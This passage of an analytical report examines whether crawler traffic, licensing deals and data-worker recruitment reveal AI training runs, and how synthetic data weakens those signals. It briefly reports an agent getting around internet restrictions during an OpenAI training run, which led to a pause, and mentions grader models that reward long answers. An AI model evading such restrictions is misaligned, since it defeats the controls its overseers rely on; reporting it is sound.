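Traffic from individual crawlers is no easier to match with training. ClaudeBot's requests fell by 46% between May 2024 and May 2025, according to Cloudflare, although Anthropic was collecting data for Claude Opus 4 until March 2025. GPTBot's requests roughly quadrupled over the same year. Cloudflare observed a steady rise from January 2025, after the cutoff for GPT-5, so the rise was not a sign of data collection for that model, OpenAI's next flagship.

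### GPTBot during OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 allow a better test because their dates don't come from crawl data. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). A broader pause followed after an agent got around internet restrictions during a training run on September 20. By September 25, OpenAI had said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

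Reinforcement learning needs tasks and graders but doesn't require a fresh supply of web pages. If OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, had kept crawling at its usual rate in August, this would show only that its crawling doesn't track reinforcement learning. A pause in pre-training would be a fairer test of whether crawling tracks training, but OpenAI might keep crawling during the pause and store the pages.

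*Monthly AI Crawler Report* (Elbeyoglu, 2026) and a later report, both from SEOmator, give monthly shares of AI crawler requests on Cloudflare's network. The table shows the shares for OpenAI's three main crawlers.

| Month in 2026 | GPTBot (training) | OAI-SearchBot (search) | ChatGPT-User (users' questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 9.4% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 12.2% |
| July | 9.7% | 1.6% | 1.3% | 12.6% |
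| August | 8.3% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 13.9% |
| September | 6.2% | 3.6% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| October | 5.5% | 4.3% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

TechnologyChecker put GPTBot at 6.26% for September, using provisional data from October 1. Elbeyoglu's 6.2% comes from a separate download nine days later, so the figure accurately reproduces Cloudflare's data. The main chart on Cloudflare Radar's *AI Insights* page shows only the five most active crawlers, so it omits GPTBot, which was no longer in the top five by September.

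GPTBot's share began falling long before August, so its drop in both months with a pause may not be related to the pauses. Its share was 12.7% in February, and Digital Applied (2026) gives 9.84% for April and 11.48% for May. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) shows a similar decline for OpenAI's bots as a whole, from 9.78% of requests by verified bots in February to 6.54% in July.

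GPTBot's share also fell by about two points between May and June, as much as it did between August and September, although OpenAI had not announced a pause. ClaudeBot's share doubled from 9.9% in May to 19.8% in June. If every other crawler had sent the same number of requests in both months, ClaudeBot's growth alone would have reduced GPTBot's share from 11.5% to about 10.2%.

SEOmator's weekly index of all AI crawler traffic allows a rough estimate of GPTBot's requests. The index was about 0.78 in July and peaked at 1.00 in the week of September 28. Multiplying it by GPTBot's share gives 7.6 for July and at most 6.2 for September. GPTBot's requests must therefore have fallen by at least 18%, so its share did not shrink only because other crawlers' traffic grew. The estimate for August is inconclusive. GPTBot's requests would have matched July's if the index had averaged 0.91.

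The September pause came too late to explain most of that month's fall in GPTBot's share. If the pause began on September 21 and GPTBot kept its August share until then, its share would have had to drop to about 2% for the last ten days to bring the monthly average down to 6.2%. It would then have had to recover to 5.5% in October. GPTBot more likely slowed down before the pause.

In August, OpenAI may have moved work from one crawler to another. GPTBot's share fell by 1.4 points and OAI-SearchBot's rose by 1.5. OpenAI's three crawlers together had a larger share than in July, even though OpenAI announced its first pause in August. By the other measure, OpenAI's share of requests by verified bots fell from 6.54% to 5.73%. Whether OpenAI's crawling rose or fell in August therefore depends on which bots are counted.

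Blocking is another possible explanation. The default blocks that Lee and Becker had announced were due to start on September 15. Free accounts would also get them unless they opted out, according to Engadget's *Cloudflare will filter out web crawlers that serve AI companies*. SEOmator found that websites refused 15.4% of GPTBot's requests in October, up from 4.9% in July, excluding six countries with unreliable data.

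Cloudflare's traffic counts include refused requests, so blocking lowers GPTBot's share only if GPTBot then sends fewer requests. Websites refused more of ClaudeBot's requests, 27.1% in October, yet its share held steady at about 12%. The new defaults may not have caused the refusals. They also apply to Googlebot on sites that block training, yet websites refused 3.7% of Googlebot's requests in both July and October. Site owners may instead have written their own rules against GPTBot.

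The data itself also changed in the week of the September pause. From the week of September 21, SEOmator found nearly identical figures for six countries, including Germany, Japan and Brazil, and suspected a single large source of traffic. On September 24, the share of web requests from all bots jumped by about two percentage points, and it rose the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker thinks Cloudflare had changed what it classifies as automated. A weekly chart of GPTBot's share could therefore show a break at the time of the pause for reasons unrelated to OpenAI.

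A fall like GPTBot's was about as likely without the pauses as with them, so the fall's likelihood ratio is close to 1. The test is still weak evidence against a close link between crawling and training, because GPTBot kept crawling after OpenAI announced the broader pause.

### Licensing dates and releases

News Corp has licensed content to two developers, so each deal can be compared with the buyer's next release. OpenAI signed on May 22, 2024, and released GPT-4o mini eight weeks later, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, seven months before the deal. Eight weeks is too short for OpenAI to have received an archive, pre-trained a model on it and tested the result, although the cutoff alone doesn't rule out the use of News Corp's older articles.

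GPT-4.1 is an equally plausible match. Its cutoff was June 2024, just after the deal, and OpenAI released it in April 2025. The gap between deal and release is therefore either eight weeks or nearly eleven months, depending on which model the analyst picks.

Meta's agreement with News Corp became public in March 2026, and Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, less than six weeks later. Meta must have begun pre-training before the announcement. It could have added News Corp's articles near the end of training, or used them in later updates, for which it was still collecting data in June. The agreement also covers live answers, which would give Meta a reason to sign just before a launch even if it never trained on the articles.

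The announcement of either deal shows at most that the buyer had secured the rights by that date, not when a training run started, because companies may negotiate for months and announce the result when it suits both sides.

### Whether recruitment gives earlier notice

Recruitment should be better evidence of timing, since some human data soon becomes outdated. The best-documented example is OpenAI's Project Mercury, which Bloomberg revealed on October 21, 2025, in *OpenAI Looks to Replace the Drudgery of Junior Bankers' Workload*. For the project, OpenAI had hired more than 100 former investment bankers at $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, the spreadsheets that banks use to value companies and plan share sales.

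Seven weeks later, on December 11, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 and reported that it scored 68.4% on an internal test of spreadsheet tasks for junior investment bankers, up from 59.1% for GPT-5.1. Bloomberg's readers therefore had advance notice of a skill that OpenAI was working on, which they would not have learned from crawler logs or news licences.

Bloomberg's October article gave readers much less notice of the date. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November, before GPT-5.2, so a reader in October could not have known which model would benefit from the bankers' work. OpenAI didn't say whether it had trained GPT-5.2 on that work. The bankers knew about the project before Bloomberg did, so contractors get earlier notice than the public.

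Recruitment of data workers is a clearer sign of training than web crawling, though not necessarily an earlier one. Crawling can happen years before a model's release, but it doesn't indicate which model will use the pages. Paying people to grade an unreleased model's answers is a better guide to timing. The end of a human-data project is harder to interpret, as Google's plan to leave Scale AI and Meta's pause in work with Mercor showed.

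### Prediction and hindsight

Matches between data signals and releases are easy to find after the event. ClaudeBot's share of crawling peaked in June 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on July 23 with data collected up to that month. An analyst could present the peak as the last big crawl before the release. Elbeyoglu instead calls the peak a "bulk re-crawl cycle", but offers no evidence that ClaudeBot was fetching old pages again. Cloudflare also expanded its classification of bots in June, which may have affected the figures.

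When a developer releases models often, a peak in its crawling is likely to fall shortly before a release by chance. Anthropic released new Claude models on six dates in 2025: February 24, May 22, August 5, September 29, October 15 and November 24. About 61% of the days that year fell within the six weeks before one of them. Even if Anthropic's crawling always peaked in the six weeks before a release, a peak in that window would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 (1 ÷ 0.61). Widening the window to the ten-month gap in the table of cutoffs would make a match nearly certain.

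No published study seems to have tested whether crawling, licences or recruitment can predict a training run or a release. A fair test would set the signal, the threshold and the time window in advance, then count false alarms and missed releases as well as successes. The signal would also need to beat a simple rule, such as predicting every day that Anthropic will release a model within six weeks. In 2025, that rule would have been right about 61% of the time, counting only that year's releases. Developers rarely publish when a training run began, so the test could score predictions of releases but rarely predictions of training.

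Changes to the underlying data could also alter the score. In August 2026, TechnologyChecker wrote that training had never exceeded 52% of AI crawling that year. Cloudflare then relabelled some crawlers, which raised the figure for June to 52.66%, and TechnologyChecker marked its claim as wrong. Few other publishers of these statistics check their earlier claims against new data.

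## How synthetic data separates data acquisition from training

Estimates of a training run's scale and timing rest on the assumptions that the developer collects data before training and that the amount collected is related to the run's size. Synthetic data weakens both assumptions, because a developer can have a model write as much of it as the run needs from pages collected years ago, shortly before training or even during it. Developers make synthetic data in several ways, each affecting different signals: rewriting text, generating problems and checking the answers, having models grade answers, and distillation.

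### Rewriting existing text

Suppose a crawler has copied a page that contains the sentence "Appius Claudius began the Via Appia in 312 BC so that Rome could move troops to Capua." The developer asks a model to rewrite the page as questions and answers, and the model writes a question about why Rome built the road and answers it from the page. The developer also has the model rewrite the same page as an encyclopaedia entry and a set of study notes. The developer then checks each version against the original and adds those that agree with it to the dataset. The website's owner can see the crawler's original visit but none of the later processing.

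Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, compared this method with repeating the original text. According to *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), the company trained an early version of the model on Wikipedia text in three ways, then tested it on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Training text | Passes over it | Score on SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76 |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39 |
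| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94 |

The model saw each fact about ten times in all three cases, so the gain of about five points came from rewriting. Most of it came from the first rewrite, so variety of wording explains only part of the gain, and clearer wording may explain the rest. In the full training run, Moonshot rewrote each collection of text at most twice. It also had a model turn mathematical documents into study notes and translate others into English.

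Rewriting can greatly increase the size of a dataset. Suppose a developer has collected 1 trillion tokens and uses a model to rewrite all of them five times at the original length. The developer gains 5 trillion training tokens with no new crawl or licence. If it also trains on the originals, 83% of its 6 trillion tokens are synthetic. But nearly all the information came from the people who wrote the original text. The rewriting model may add a little that it learned in its own training, including mistakes.

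An analyst who knew the size of that crawl could still badly underestimate the training computation. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, training on the 5 trillion rewritten tokens takes 25 times as much computation as training on the original 1 trillion.

Rewriting a collection five times may produce much less than five times the text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) used a model to rephrase web documents as Wikipedia-style articles of up to 1,024 tokens. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for documents in the source collection. At that rate, five rewrites of 1 trillion tokens yield about 2.8 trillion.

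The amount of rewritten text that helps a model is also limited. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl, and a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote samples of it. With larger amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds natural text reached the same prediction error 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than using natural text. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%.

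Leading developers may gain less, because they filter their web text first. Kang and colleagues liken rewriting text into high-quality prose to aggressive filtering, so part of the speed-up may come from cleaning up bad pages. Their projections suggest that larger models do less well with a high synthetic share. They caution against assuming, without testing, that the same trends hold above 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens.

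If a 30% synthetic share is right for large models too, a 10-trillion-token dataset still needs 7 trillion tokens of natural text. The developer could make the other 3 trillion by rewriting some of that text, so it would have to collect 30% less. Crawling and archive licensing would shrink relative to the size of the training run, but the developer would still need a large store of text worth rewriting.

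### Generating problems and checking the answers

A model can also write new problems, as long as something can check the answers. For example, it might ask how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. A short program counts 47. The model then writes eight solutions, and three of them give 47 as the answer. The developer can keep those three as examples to imitate, or use reinforcement learning to make the model more likely to produce answers like them.

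DeepSeek showed in January 2025 how much a model can learn from problems with checkable answers. After pre-training, its R1-Zero model was trained using simple rules that scored its answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding, without human-written solutions to imitate. DeepSeek reported that the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during this training. DeepSeek still needed problems with known answers and a base model already trained on trillions of tokens of mostly human text.

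Moonshot used models to generate training tasks for Kimi K2, along with most of the software tools it had to use. The company took more than 3,000 real tools from the code-sharing site GitHub and used models to generate over 20,000 more, for fields such as financial trading and robot control. Models then wrote tasks with rubrics and simulated both the users and the tools' responses. A judge model compared each attempt at a task with its rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones. This produced tens of thousands of training examples, some of which a developer might otherwise have ordered from a data vendor.

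For coding, Moonshot replaced the simulation with real software environments and could run over 10,000 of them at once. Much of the material in them came from people. Moonshot built tasks from bug reports and proposed changes on GitHub, and checked answers to programming problems with human-written tests from its pre-training data. It also had experts annotate mathematics and science questions.

Bad checks do the most damage on hard problems. Let p be the share of attempts that are correct and f the share of wrong attempts that pass the check by mistake. If every correct attempt passes, then

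share of kept answers that are wrong = (1 − p)f ÷ (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a check accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem half the time, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it solves the problem only 2% of the time, 71% are wrong. Even published tests can accept wrong answers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a paper on the Russian company Yandex's Alice models, reports that some tests in BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python problems, did not adequately check what the code should do. Programming specialists investigated the failures and corrected or extended the tests for some of the tasks.

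Generating data with a model and checking the results therefore reduces orders for worked solutions and simple RL environments. Developers still need reliable checks and difficult starting problems, and may pay specialists more to provide them. The method works much better for code and mathematics than for work that has no quick test, such as advising a tenant or writing a eulogy.

### Letting a model grade in place of people

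When work can't be checked with a quick test, developers have traditionally paid people to compare answers. A model can do much of this comparison too. Suppose a grader model receives two versions of a condolence letter and three written criteria: the letter should mention the person who died, offer specific help and avoid clichés. One version meets all three and the other meets only the first. The grader picks the better version, and training makes the model being trained more likely to write like that.

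In Kimi K2's reinforcement learning, the model graded its own answers by comparing them in pairs. Moonshot gave it general criteria for a good assistant, rules against gaming the score, and criteria that its human data team had written for particular kinds of request. Moonshot first trained the model to grade using public and in-house preference data. It then kept updating the grader on tasks with checkable answers, so that the grader's judgements would improve along with the model.

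Synthetic data shrinks orders for preference comparisons the most. In a hypothetical case, a developer needs 1 million comparisons at three minutes each, or 50,000 hours of work. If people make 2% of them and a model makes the rest, the developer buys only 1,000 hours for the same amount of training. Analysts then lose some of their best evidence of when training takes place.

People still have to decide what counts as a good answer and check whether the automated grader's scores match their judgment. A grader that scores long answers slightly too high will train the model to write long ones, and its own scores won't reveal the problem. Developers can therefore replace most of the human grading hours more safely than they can replace the small sample of human grades used to test the grader.

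### Distillation from another model

In the invented lease project from earlier, a lawyer wrote an example answer explaining that unpaid rent cancels a tenant's right to leave. With distillation, the developer would instead send the lease and the question to a stronger model, the teacher, and train its own model, the student, to imitate the teacher's answer. Repeating this with 100,000 leases and questions might transfer much of the teacher's knowledge of leases to the student without involving a lawyer.

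In a newer variant, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores it token by token, so training corrects the student's own mistakes. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports using this method with several teachers for its smallest model, in place of the usual stage of training on example answers.

When a developer trains a model on a teacher model's output, the queries appear in another company's records only if that company runs the teacher as a service. Most large developers distil their own big models into smaller, cheaper ones, and nobody outside the company sees the queries. A developer can also download an open model and run it on its own machines. SK Telecom, a South Korean company, generated new pre-training text for its A.X K2 model with stronger open models as well as its own, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). The makers of those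 open models would have had no record of this.

Distillation reduces purchases of expert solutions. It can also reduce the need for text on specialised subjects, because the teacher has already learned from such text. A developer still needs a capable teacher and a good range of questions. The developer also still depends on people indirectly, since somebody must have paid for the teacher's data. If the same developer bought that data earlier, a single expert contract in 2025 could influence several models released in 2026 and later.

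### How much training data is synthetic

Trinity Large is an open model from the American company Arcee AI. For its pre-training, DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens of web, code and science text, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). About 6.5 trillion came from rewriting selected web pages, 1 trillion from similar work in other languages, and 0.8 trillion from rewriting and improving code. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large* also attributes the synthetic text to DatologyAI.

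The dataset contained 20 trillion tokens, and Arcee trained on 17 trillion of them. If DatologyAI included each of the 8 trillion synthetic tokens once, they made up 40% of the dataset. Their share of the training tokens would then be between 29% and 47%, depending on which 3 trillion Arcee left out, and was probably close to 40%. That is more than the 30% that Kang and colleagues found best for small models, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because DatologyAI selected good documents first, while Kang and colleagues sampled unfiltered ones.

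Most of Trinity's synthetic text was derived from human writing, so people supplied much more than 60% of the information in the training data, even though 40% of the tokens were synthetic. There is no accepted unit for measuring that information. A thousand rewrites of one page may contain barely more information than the page itself, while a checked solution to a new mathematics problem can contain something nobody had written down.

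A dataset may also be several steps removed from the original crawl, because a developer can get most of it from data another company has published instead of crawling for it. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that about 70% of the 12.5 trillion pre-training tokens for Motif 3, a model with a focus on Korean, came from Nvidia's Nemotron collections, or nearly 9 trillion tokens. Nemotron mixes natural text with text that models have rewritten, so only part of that 70% is synthetic.

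Nvidia has also used models to reduce its need for text originally written in particular languages. For its Nemotron 3.5 models, it had a model translate English documents into twelve Indian languages, check the results and rewrite the failures. It then used a mixture of translated and natural text in Indian languages for 10% of a 100-billion-token training run, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). Without the translations, Nvidia would have needed more pages from Indian websites to get the same amount of text. People reviewed only a sample of the documents, to improve the instructions and checks.

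### Why developers still buy and collect human data

The human-data vendor Mercor took in 70% more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. If synthetic data were simply replacing people, vendors' sales should have fallen that year. Even allowing for customers who had left Scale AI, the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that developers need much less expert work.

A more likely explanation is that developers now pay people for different work, such as writing tasks rather than grading answers. One difficult task with a good rubric can produce thousands of graded attempts, so an hour of writing tasks is worth more to a developer than an hour of grading answers. Spending on people can then rise while the share of training tokens written by people falls. The advertisements described earlier for highly paid specialists fit this explanation.

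Yandex's tests for its Alice models involved work that is hard to automate. Specialists in subjects such as medicine and law looked for factual errors in several models' answers and wrote questions based on those errors. A second specialist answered each question without seeing the first one's answer, and a third settled disagreements. This process corrected about 20% of the initial annotations. If experts disagree that often on questions that are supposed to have clear answers, developers have good reason to keep paying them to check each other's work.

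Models also need facts about recent events. A model whose data ends in May can't work out who won an election in September by rewriting older pages. The developer has to obtain a report of the result, so developers will keep crawling and licensing news. But the amount they collect will indicate little about how much they train, because the quantities are small. Even with five full-length rewrites added to each original, the thousand articles a day in the earlier example would supply only 2.2 billion tokens a year. Developers can also supply recent facts through live access, without any training.

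Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that developers can replace some data with computation by generating synthetic data, but still need some varied, real-world data for unusual cases and new subjects. Nobody has measured how much real-world data a given amount of computation can replace. The amount probably differs between subjects, since developers can check synthetic code with a compiler but have no comparable automatic test for a description of a rare disease.

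Training on the output of earlier models can also make a model lose quality and variety, which researchers call "model collapse". Some have argued that even 1% synthetic data is enough to cause it. Kang and colleagues found no such damage from rewritten text in a single round of training. They projected that training on most mixtures of synthetic and natural text would eventually lead to lower error than training on Common Crawl alone.

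Results were worse for invented textbooks, which a model wrote from short prompts rather than from an existing page. Models trained only on them made notably larger errors than models trained on Common Crawl. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook Common Crawl after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds never did. The difference between rewritten pages and invented textbooks supports the view that the human source matters more than who wrote the final wording. The experiments covered only one round, so they can't rule out damage over several generations of models.

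### How much computing generation needs

Generating data instead of collecting it takes computing power, but may not take much. In the fivefold example, the rewriting model reads 5 trillion tokens and writes another 5 trillion. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP to do this. Training a new model on the 5 trillion generated tokens, at 20 tokens per parameter, takes 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so generating the data adds about 2% to the training compute.

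A small rewriting model may be good enough. Kang and colleagues found that text from an 8-billion-parameter model was more useful than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but text from a 70-billion-parameter model was no better than the 8-billion-parameter model's and sometimes worse. A thousand H100 chips running at a tenth of their maximum speed could rewrite the trillion tokens five times in under three weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $900,000, a small fraction of the roughly $50 million a year that OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp.

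A larger generator would leave a clearer trace. One with 100 billion active parameters would need 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same job, equal to 27% of the training computation. Reinforcement learning also generates a lot of text. In these cases, a developer that buys less data needs noticeably more chips, and analysts can estimate chip counts more precisely than data purchases.

It is hard to tell from power use whether chips are generating training text or answering customers' questions, because the two are nearly the same work for a chip. The distinction would be clearer at a company with few customers, since training would be one of the few plausible reasons for it to run thousands of chips to generate text.

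Synthetic data can also be generated outside the developer's own data centres, as may have happened for Trinity Large. DatologyAI produced that model's synthetic text with software designed to spread the work over different clusters and types of chip. A company that prepares data for several developers would know how much each had ordered and when, much as a human-data vendor does. An analyst who watched only crawlers, publishers and labelling companies would miss such a company.

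### What Anthropic reported about distillation

A company that runs a teacher model as a service can see the queries sent to it. On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using Claude as a teacher model without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

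| Developer | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Main subjects of the queries |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading with rubrics, politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude in two of the ways described above: to grade answers against rubrics for reinforcement learning, and to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would make training examples for a reasoning model.

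Anthropic says it detected MiniMax's queries while they were still arriving, before MiniMax released the model it was training, and confirmed the timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. If this account is right, Anthropic knew that a competitor was preparing a model and which skills it wanted the model to have, without seeing the competitor's crawling, contracts or chips.

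Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic published totals and an approximate example of a query, but not the underlying records. Anthropic said it identified the three companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) attributed the accusation to Anthropic rather than presenting it as established fact.

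The queries could also have other explanations. Any company that builds a coding product on Claude might move its traffic to a new version within a day. Developers also query competitors' models to compare them with their own, which doesn't require training on the answers. Millions of similar queries about a few skills fit distillation better than ordinary testing, but Anthropic saw only the questions and Claude's replies, not which replies a developer kept. It also didn't name the MiniMax model or say how long before the release it had noticed the queries.

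Anthropic also has interests in the dispute, since it competes with all three companies and supports American export controls on chips. In the same post, it argued that the Chinese developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, and that this strengthens the case for export controls. Testing the claim about progress would require comparing models trained with and without Claude's answers, because counts of exchanges can't establish it.

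The amounts are small compared with a pre-training dataset. If we assume 2,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges total 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2. DeepSeek's 150,000 total 0.3 billion. But a small number of good examples can matter in post-training, and Moonshot's own tool-use dataset contained only tens of thousands of examples. However, a single coding task can take dozens of exchanges, so DeepSeek's 150,000 might represent only a few thousand tasks.

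*Kimi K2* describes candidate answers from an earlier Kimi model and other in-house models. Anthropic gave no dates for Moonshot's queries, so the paper doesn't establish whether they contributed to any model's training. They could have contributed to a later model or to none.

Anthropic said it was sharing technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. A government could therefore learn about distillation from several providers, while the public would depend on what those providers chose to announce.

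### Which signals synthetic data weakens most

Of the three signals, crawler traffic is the one that synthetic data weakens most. It was the only one even roughly related to the number of training tokens, and that relationship breaks when a developer rewrites the pages it has collected. A developer can also slow its crawler and keep making new training text from pages it has already stored. Crawling will still show that a developer wants recent pages, but it may need them for search as much as for training.

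Synthetic data also makes human-data contracts a less informative signal. Model grading replaces many of the human rankings that would help date a training run. A model can turn one expert's task into many variants, so the number of tasks in an order is a weaker guide to the scale of training. But developers still need people to write hard problems and check the graders, and these orders show which skills they want their models to learn.

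Synthetic data weakens licensing agreements the least as a signal of training, because they contained little information about its scale to begin with. Most new agreements cover live access to current articles, which a model can't generate. The signal weakens mainly for bulk purchases of training archives, since a developer that can rewrite one archive several times has less reason to buy a second on the same subject.
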